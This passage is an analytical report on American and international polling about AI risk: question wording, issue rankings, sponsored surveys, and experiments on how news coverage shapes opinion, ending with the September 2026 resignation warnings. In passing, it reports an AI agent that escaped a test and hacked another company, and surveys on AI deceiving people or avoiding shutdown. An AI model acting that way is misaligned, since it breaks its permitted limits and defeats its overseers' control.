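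The most positive views of AI come from Asia, and China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore are among the most optimistic countries in the Stanford report. One explanation is that much of the region is young. Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* describes an analysis of 2025 Ipsos data in which 80% of Indonesians, 75% of Malaysians and 67% of Indians said that AI products excited them. All three countries have a median age under 35. Mexico, Peru and South Africa, which are also young, passed 60%. But some older Asian countries were more excited than their age would predict. Young Americans are also the most pessimistic adults in their country about AI's effect on society, which suggests that youth itself does not make people keen on AI. Young countries also tend to be poorer and growing faster, which may matter more than age.

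Trust in government is a more likely explanation. People in Southeast Asia have the highest trust in their governments to regulate AI responsibly, according to a review of international surveys by the Singaporean accountancy body ISCA. Americans have little such trust. Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to a wider distrust, in which people see AI as another product of an economy "rigged for the rich and powerful". These surveys can't show whether trust in regulators makes people relaxed about AI or whether contented people are more trusting in general.

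News coverage shows the same regional pattern. Piper and Pearman found more caution in North American stories than in those from China, India and the Middle East. Readers may be learning caution from their newspapers, or reporters may share the mood of their society. Comparing these regions is a poor way to tell which, because they also differ in income, politics and recent growth.

Some of the difference may come from the surveys themselves. Ipsos interviews people mainly online, and in countries where many people lack good internet access, an online sample leans towards educated and urban people, who probably have more to gain from AI. The questions also mean different things in different places. Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that large numbers of people in many countries have heard of AI but never used it, so a question that is easy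 in one country can confuse people in another. The Ipsos question on excitement asks whether people agree with a positive statement, which makes it easy to agree out of politeness.

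## How question wording and competing issues change the picture

In October 2025, 53% of American adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity, in a poll that YouGov (2025) ran for Yahoo. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans each month from January to July 2026 to name the country's most important problem, no more than 1% named computers or technology in any month. These results can both be right because YouGov asked whether a specific danger would ever happen, while Gallup asked what mattered most today and gave no list to choose from. Someone can expect AI to destroy humanity eventually and still consider the cost of living more pressing.

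### Asking about extinction in different words

YouGov asked 1,770 people how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". On the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20% chose "very likely", 34% "somewhat likely", 32% "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all". (The first two total 53%, not 54%, because of rounding.) A report could accurately say that most Americans called this outcome likely, or that four in five did not call it very likely. "Destroy humanity" is also vague, and some people may have taken it to mean that AI will ruin human life rather than kill everyone.

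The missing date can change a person's answer. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction in any given year. The chance of extinction within n years is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 10% over 20 years and just over 50% over 140 years. That person could honestly answer "unlikely" to a question about the next 20 years and "likely" to YouGov's question.

People's concern about AI ending the human race can differ from how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might be very concerned, while someone who thinks extinction is certain but centuries away might not be. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about this possibility, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question in 2025 and found more concern than in March of that year. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's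 effect* reports a version that asked about "a technology" instead of AI, on which 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Excluding the 14% who gave neither answer, 48% were concerned.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, got a much stronger response by asking about a lesser harm and adding a condition.

| What people judged | Strongest answer | Next answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will destroy humanity at some point (YouGov, 2025) | 20% very likely | 34% somewhat likely |
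| AI might end the human race (YouGov, 2023) | 19% very concerned | 27% somewhat concerned |
| A technology might end the human race (YouGov) | 14% very concerned | 26% somewhat concerned |
| Advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | About half very likely | – |

Someone who expects companies to build good safeguards can still call harm very likely in the last row. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that safeguards will be missing, and puts the chance of serious harm at 80% without them and 5% with them. This person's overall estimate of serious harm is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 28%. A headline that gave the 80% figure without its condition would nearly triple that estimate.

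Answers also depend on who the question says is at risk. In October 2025, 48.6% of adults surveyed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) said AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said so for the average American. People may have been thinking of elections or the news when asked about society, and of everyday life when asked about the average American.

Asking for a percentage would show what people mean by "likely". If the four answers to YouGov's question stood for 60%, 25%, 3% and 0%, the average estimate of the chance of destruction would be about 21%, and only a fifth of the public would think destruction more likely than not. If they stood for 90%, 65%, 20% and 2%, the average would be about 47%, and more than half the public would think destruction more likely than not. The published figures fit either reading. But people often write 50% when they have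 no idea, and few have a feel for the difference between 1% and 0.01%. Pollsters who ask for percentages should publish the whole spread of answers as well as the average.

### Agreement, guesses and earlier questions

YouGov's results seem to show some agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster puts forward. Between 53% and 64% of people called each of the five predictions likely, even though some of them conflict. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both likely. Some of these people may have meant that either could happen, which is coherent, but then they were using "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "possible" than to "probable".

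A pollster can correct for agreement bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 53% of one half agree that AI will probably destroy humanity, and 57% of the other half agree that humanity will probably survive AI. The two figures should add up to 100% but come to 110%. Subtracting half the excess from each gives 48% for destruction.

People also make up answers on the spot. Many have never considered whether AI will destroy humanity, so they answer based on their mood or the last thing they read. YouGov didn't offer "not sure" for the five predictions, but 13% chose it on the question just before, which asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative. If 13% had also chosen "not sure" on the extinction question, and half of them would otherwise have called destruction likely, the share calling it likely would have fallen to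 about 47%.

The answers to the previous question also cast doubt on the 53% figure. Only 47% said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6% of the sample said AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't call its effect mostly negative. Some of them may have chosen "not sure", but few people who firmly expected extinction would be unsure whether AI's effect was negative.

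Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing things to mind. YouGov asked 22 questions about AI before the one on extinction, though only chatbot users answered some of them. The questions covered fake content, addiction, romance with chatbots and whether chatbots make people dumber. Answering them may leave a person gloomier about AI, or calmer if they have just recalled how useful ChatGPT is. Gallup's question about the most important problem comes fifth in its survey and doesn't mention any particular issue.

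The size of such effects is hard to guess, so researchers test them by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. In the same poll, YouGov did this with a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House, showing one half a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it, a difference well within the margin of error, so even an obvious nudge sometimes has no measurable effect. The same design would work for the question about extinction. Half the sample could see "by 2050" in place of "at some point in the future", or be given a "not sure" option.

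These problems weaken the 53% figure more than the 20%, because someone who is guessing or being agreeable will probably choose "somewhat likely" over "very likely". A cautious reading is that up to a fifth of Americans held a fairly firm belief that AI would destroy humanity, and another third found the idea plausible once a pollster mentioned it.

### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

One survey shows the gap between concern and priority especially well because it asked the same sample about both in the same week. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the 3,554 adults Pew Research Center surveyed in July were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Pew also asked voters, without giving them a list, which issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. It published every answer that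 reached 4%, and AI was not among them.

Other polls from 2026 fit the same pattern. For its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), Navigator Research asked likely voters in competitive districts to pick one priority for Congress. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) records people's first and second choices from a list of issues. In October, the Associated Press and NORC instead let people rate each issue separately, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Sanders and Catalini's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026).

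| Task | Poll in 2026 | AI | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem, no list | Gallup, July | Under 0.5% | Immigration, 12% |
| Name one issue for candidates to discuss, no list | Pew, July | Under 4% | Healthcare, 5% |
| Pick one priority for Congress from a list | Navigator, May | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Pick the top two issues from a list | Puck, July | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
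| Say whether each issue is among the most important for your vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% | Cost of living, 84% |
| Say whether each goal should be a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living, about 80% |
| Say how concerned you are about each issue | Pew, July | 49% very concerned | Electricity prices, 54% very concerned |

The share of people who call AI important depends mostly on whether the question makes them choose between issues. When people rate issues separately, they can call all of them important. Gallup instead asks people to name the country's most important problem, and they give about 1.3 answers each. If every American thought AI was the fifth most important problem, it would score 100% on a rating question with a low bar for "important" and 0% on Gallup's. A low score when people have to choose therefore can't show that they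 are indifferent to AI.

Some concern about AI is also counted under other categories. A person who fears losing a job to software may answer "unemployment" in a Gallup poll. Navigator did not offer AI as an option in its four previous surveys, so it has no trend data. Most of the low figures date from before September, while both AP-NORC figures come from October, so the table doesn't show whether AI rose up the list during the autumn.

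AI was a second-tier issue in the November midterms. In AP-NORC's October poll, it came far behind the economy (85%), health care (69%) and the war in Iran (64%). The share of registered voters who considered passing new AI laws a high priority was about the same as for investigating the Trump administration and higher than for ending military aid to Israel. AI was also a hard issue to vote on, since 51% of respondents in Pew's July survey said they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

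Data centres were a partial exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. It also reports that in Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, opponents of local data centres voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, and these groups overlap, so the exit poll can't show how many people voted for him because of data centres.

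### Electricity, jobs and catastrophe

As far as separate polls can be compared, people worry more about AI's everyday harms than about catastrophe. In Pew's July survey, 54% were very concerned about the price of electricity and 44% about people being unable to find work. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 19% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 41% about human extinction.

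Much of the worry about electricity has little to do with AI. Petrol prices rose during the war with Iran, and the share of Americans very concerned about them went from 34% in January to 56% in July. But data centres use a lot of power, and the US Energy Information Administration links growth in commercial and industrial demand partly to them. They are also visible, and Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

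Question wording can affect poll results even on a concrete issue such as a local data centre. Early in the year, Annenberg found 49% of respondents against a data centre in their community and 21% in favour. In September, Quinnipiac found 72% against and 21% in favour. Opposition may have grown over the summer, but the identical support in both polls suggests another explanation. About 30% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side, compared with 7% of Quinnipiac's, and people without a strong view may lean towards "oppose" when a poll offers no neutral option.

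Fear for jobs has grown faster than worry about AI in general. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Both polls predate most of the agent incidents of 2026, so layoffs and predictions of layoffs probably contributed more to the rise than stories about AI escaping control.

Other possible causes of human extinction also compete with AI for public concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, at least four of them worried more people than AI did. In another early survey, which made people choose the single most likely cause, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. People's answers mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely and how near it seems, so those who worry more about high monthly electricity bills than about extinction don't necessarily think the bills are worse.

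### Whether people who use AI can really fear it

Using AI and fearing it are both common. In YouGov's October 2025 poll, 47% of adults expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. In the same poll, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users, or about 49% of all adults, found chatbots helpful. Some people argue that public fear of AI must be shallow because the same public keeps using it.

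The argument is reasonable for harms that people bring on themselves. If half of chatbot users had said chatbots were addictive and dangerous for them but kept using them, one could fairly doubt that they meant it. But only 5% of users worried about becoming addicted and another 3% felt they already were, so it is unsurprising that few stopped.

Using AI is weak evidence that someone doesn't sincerely fear extinction or mass unemployment. A worried accountant who gave up ChatGPT would lose a tool that helps her every day, without noticeably changing the chance of a catastrophe. Her employer may also require her to use it. People who sincerely fear climate change still drive to work for similar reasons. She might instead support a law that binds everybody, and most Americans do say they want more regulation.

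"Using AI" also covers very different habits. A third of the users in YouGov's poll used chatbots rarely, and another third, about 19% of all adults, used them daily or frequently. Most users found chatbots helpful for tasks such as answering factual questions and writing, but 83% of all adults called a romantic relationship with one unacceptable.

The issue rankings are better evidence than chatbot use that concern about AI is shallow. If people had strong fears, more of them would presumably name AI without prompting or vote on it. But ranking AI low doesn't make people's beliefs about its risks false. A better test would ask what people would give up for safer AI, such as cheaper services or faster medical progress. Quinnipiac partly did this in September 2026, when 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but most respondents would not feel any loss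 from slower development.

### What advocacy-sponsored polls add

General pollsters have limited room for AI, so they tend to ask one or two broad questions. Campaign groups pay for longer surveys on narrower subjects. The Future of Life Institute, for example, asked separately about expert-level and superhuman AI, and about whether people knew that AI systems can deceive humans or act to avoid shutdown. Such questions are useful, but the sponsor wants the public to be worried, and its choice of questions can produce worry even if the results are reported accurately.

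The institute sorted people into high, moderate and low knowledge of AI, partly by whether they correctly answered questions about deception and resistance to shutdown. It reported that people with high scores were even more likely to see AI's risks as good reasons not to develop it. This link could come partly from how the institute measured knowledge. People who already think badly of AI would tend to agree that it deceives people, and so would score as knowledgeable. The result therefore may not mean that learning about AI makes people more cautious.

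Anyone checking a sponsored poll should start with the full questionnaire, in the order people saw it, and look for conditions such as "without proper safeguards" that a press release may drop. The sponsor should also publish the sampling method and the results of every question, since it can otherwise release only the three most favourable answers out of thirty. It also helps to compare the poll with the most similar question from a pollster with no stake in the result. In polls from the same month, about half of the institute's respondents called significant harm very likely, while 20% of YouGov's said the same of AI destroying humanity. The two questions describe different outcomes, so the gap doesn't discredit the institute's figure, but it does mean that the figure shouldn't be reported as half the country thinking extinction is very likely.

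The same checks apply to polls that AI companies or their allies pay for. A company that asked whether America should let China take the lead in AI would probably find much less support for slowing down.

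## Experiments on how coverage changes opinion

Polls show that concern about AI and coverage of AI rose together in 2023, but not that one caused the other. Worried people may read more about AI. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are worried, and half of them read AI stories, compared with a quarter of the other 600. Then 57% of readers and 31% of non-readers are worried, even if the stories have changed nobody's mind. People who care about a subject may also overreport how much they have seen about it, and *Messages received* warns that such self-reports can produce artificial correlations with political opinions.

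Random assignment deals with both problems, because it makes the groups about equally worried before anyone sees a story.

### Altered news broadcasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder describe the classic test of agenda-setting in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch television news in converted offices at Yale over six days. On the first day, participants rated the importance of eight national problems. For the next four days, they watched the previous evening's network news, not knowing that the researchers had replaced some stories with real ones from an archive. On the last day, they rated the problems again.

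In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of problems and did not move in the second group's. After allowing for people's starting views, the groups' ratings differed by about 1.7 points on a scale from 4 to 20. That is a fairly modest difference for a jump of four places, so the problems in the middle of the list probably had similar ratings.

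A second experiment the following February compared groups who saw extra stories about defence, pollution or inflation. Defence rose from sixth to fourth in importance and pollution from fifth to second. Inflation didn't move, but it had started at 18.5 out of 20. An issue that few people rank highly has much more room to rise, and AI was such an issue for most of 2026.

The samples were tiny, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, not individuals, so one talkative viewer could have influenced a large part of an experimental group. Two follow-up experiments also found agenda-setting, which makes a chance result less likely. The effect was weaker among people who mentally argued with the stories, who tended to know more about politics. If the same is true of AI coverage, it should most influence people who know little about AI.

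### Publishing on randomly chosen dates

An office at Yale is still an odd place to watch the news. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, moved the experiment into real newsrooms. Over nearly five years they persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to help, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. Each experiment worked like this:

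1. The researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. AI was not among them.
2. Between two and five outlets agreed to write about a particular subject within that area.
3. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news.
4. A random draw decided in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish.
5. The researchers counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

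They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, the outlets published about three extra articles in the chosen week. Posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Over the week, there were 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an ordinary day's volume or roughly a tenth of a week's. The increase was about the same among Democrats and Republicans.

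The researchers selected the week at random, so existing public interest in the subject or an outside event can't easily explain the difference. People were also free to ignore the coverage. But the outlets couldn't use breaking news, and the researchers selected only from weeks they expected to be quiet, so the result may not hold for a week like the one in which OpenAI admitted its agent had hacked Hugging Face.

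An increase in posts also doesn't show that people are more worried. The balance of opinion in the posts shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position, but this could be because different people joined in rather than because anyone changed their mind.

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), a later set of experiments with one major outlet, suggests that changing minds is harder. It tested coverage of crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Editorial decisions had large effects on what readers knew but approximately none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. Coverage may have more influence on whether people think companies can control an AI agent, because fewer people have settled views on that than on crime or the economy.

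### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a well-known example, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Extinction risk could distract readers, if reading about it makes them worry less about biased software or fake videos. It could also distract institutions, if it takes up regulators' time or research funders' money. Experiments on readers can test only the first possibility.

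Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and all were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or outlet.

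Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that strong if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four of them would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

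| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
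| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The results give little support to the idea that extinction stories distract people from immediate harms. Distraction should make the figures for immediate harm negative, but only one of the seven is negative, and that result did not reappear in the larger third study. In the first study, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm.

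A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The third study was large enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales for immediate harm, based on a calculation from its published p-values. The one negative result still deserves a little caution, because half the people in that study were British and the third study had no British participants.

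Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion also applies only to ratings, and distraction might still appear if people had to choose which danger the government should deal with first. A comparison with people who saw no headlines also doesn't show what happens when an editor runs an extinction story instead of one about bias, because those readers miss the story about bias. That loss was probably small in practice, at least until late 2024, because existential risk was among the less common harms in AI news.

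Whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's current harms remains an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds several of them weak. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead, but it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

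### Messages and messengers

Campaigners want to know which messages work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to regular people about AI catastrophe. There is less research on such messages than on headlines, and some of it isn't randomised.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises a 2021 survey experiment by Bingaman and co-authors, in which framing AI as progress made people more supportive of related policies, while framing it as a risk reduced support.

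In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were a person changes readers' views of it. They randomly assigned Americans to read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". Another group read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks. The analysis covers 815 people who passed a reading test.

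Hou and colleagues found that humanlike language made little or no difference to opinions. This is some reason to doubt that the phrase "went rogue" did much by itself to alarm readers about the Hugging Face hack, though the study used neutral explanatory articles rather than news of an incident.

The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came to think less well of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was inconclusive.

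But Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after reading, and did not compare them with another group. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which could explain part of that change. The result for society as a whole is more reliable.

A talk at Harvard seemed to have an even larger effect. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of existential risk among 89 people in the audience rose from 50% to 70%, with larger changes among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. The study had no control group, and the audience was not typical of the public, since they had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk and their median estimate was already 50%.

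The most suggestive evidence about messengers comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, and people in the groups now found catastrophe plausible. Most of them had never heard of the hack, although it had been international news for weeks.

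Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable, but its researchers changed several other things at once. In the second script, they acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with an argument that AI is dehumanising. A better test would tell a random half of a large sample about the executives' warnings and the other half about the hack, and keep everything else the same.

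Scientists may be more persuasive than executives. In two preregistered experiments, *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) found that messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, indirectly through hope and more favourable beliefs. This evidence concerns building support, and a scientific consensus about danger might affect opinion quite differently.

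### Whether extinction messages fail to mobilise people

Some people who take extinction risk seriously think campaigners should stop leading with it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that governments will not stand up to the technology industry unless voters care about AI, and that three years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass movement. They suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They therefore want campaigns to begin with jobs and children, and argue that the resulting laws on safety testing, audits and liability could later help prevent catastrophes too.

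The main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also scored well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

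As with polls that make people choose between issues, a message that ranks low may still have an effect. The survey also records what people expect would make them act, which may differ from what they do. The team's focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could greatly lower its average, as happened with mental health.

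Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous scientists' warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They accept that search data are volatile and a limited measure of public concern, and that nobody has tested their psychological explanations on AI messages. The lack of a mass movement is also weak evidence that extinction warnings fail to mobilise people. In their five-country survey, 57% of people were worried about AI and jobs, yet AI still ranked low among public problems, so by that standard warnings about jobs had not mobilised people either.

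Campaigners may want to persuade politicians as well as the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a later essay with a similar argument, acknowledges that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly.

Events in 2026 have weakened part of the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that loss of control had no precedent in human experience, but an AI agent has since escaped a test and broken into another company. In AP-NORC's September poll, keeping AI under human control mattered to about as many Americans as protecting workers did. That month's extinction warnings, and the change in opinion around them, test the message more directly. But data centres mattered more visibly than catastrophe in the November elections, which fits the advice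 to start with things people can see from their homes.

### From experiments to everyday news

Most of these experiments measured opinions soon after people saw the material. Iyengar and his co-authors waited 24 hours, and the effect King, Schneer and White found faded after a few days. A single story may therefore have little effect a month later. But a story reported every day, as the Hugging Face hack was for much of the summer, might keep concern high even if the effect of each report fades quickly.

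Experiments also make people read headlines they would normally skip. Suppose the existential headlines raise a rating by 0.28 points among people who read them, but only one person in ten does. The average for the whole public would rise by 0.028 points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Experiments have the opposite problem with people who have already seen many similar stories, because they measure the effect of five more headlines rather than of the coverage as a whole.

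Outside experiments, readers also see competing messages. In their second experiment, Iyengar and his co-authors removed stories about the other two problems they were studying, which probably helped the remaining one stand out. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But Engagious describes the script's arguments as weak, so the safety message has not yet been tested against a strong opposing message.

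An opinion can change without any change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes a way to measure both. Participants talked with a chatbot, rated their support for a petition from 1 to 7, and could then sign the real petition with their name and email address. A participant who moves from 4 to 5 may still not sign, and one who was already at 7 may sign simply because they were asked. A study of news coverage could use the same method, with an article in place of the chatbot.

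Stated support for AI regulation may have little room left to grow. People in the first round of Engagious' focus groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, the main effect of coverage might be to make people care enough about safety rules to base their vote on them. An experiment that measures only whether people favour the rules could miss that effect.

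## Coverage and opinion around the September 2026 extinction warnings

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the opening of his seven-post thread, in which he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days the thread had more than 100 million views, and pollsters were asking Americans whether AI might destroy humanity.

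The episode is an imperfect natural experiment, in which an outside event lets researchers compare opinion without assigning anyone at random. It had a clear date and message, and it reached people who would never sign up for a study. But few pollsters had asked the right questions in August, which leaves little to compare later answers with, and September was full of other AI news that could also have changed opinion.

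### From a thread to the Senate

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the reply early the next morning, along with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive".

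On 9 September, Wikipedia editors created an article about Coxon. By the next day he had appeared on CNN's Anderson Cooper 360, and Comic Sands, a site that mostly covers celebrities and viral posts, had covered the story in *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns* (2026). Wired and Time also interviewed him.

Politicians reacted just as fast. The Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for his colleagues. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

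Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, he published an essay around 12 September asking America's leading AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. This is apparently the essay that paddo describes as Amodei's "plan to keep building". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can slow down without stopping, but they would give readers opposite ideas of what Amodei proposed.

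### How large the reaction was

The thread had over 110 million views when Axios wrote about it that week and 169 million by 13 September. Lichtenberg compares it with earlier resignations. The table also includes Matt Shumer's February essay on AI and jobs, which Lichtenberg leaves out.

| Warning | Date | Message | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
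| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer's essay | February 2026 | AI will soon upend office work | 65 million in about two days |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in about five days |

The counts cover different lengths of time, and X's audience and ranking software changed between 2024 and 2026. The counts also measure views, not people. Lichtenberg mistakes views for accounts when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" were sending a message about AI.

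Counts of news stories, television minutes or Google searches would measure the reaction better, but nobody appears to have published any for the weeks around 8 September. An easy test would be to extend Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 chart of searches for "AI extinction" to September 2026. Without such data, the size of the reaction has to be judged from where the story appeared. An obscure employee got onto CNN and into the Senate within two days, which is clearly exceptional coverage.

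### The warnings of 2023

Experts had been issuing such warnings for years. In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose standing should have given it much more weight than Coxon's warning.

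The statement had little apparent effect in the one poll series that can be used to test for it. In the spring of 2023, before the statement, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 people the same question on 20 November, 43% were concerned (18% very and 25% somewhat). The three-point fall is barely larger than chance would easily produce. The two polls were more than half a year apart, so concern may have risen in June and faded by November, but the statement evidently didn't produce a large and lasting increase.

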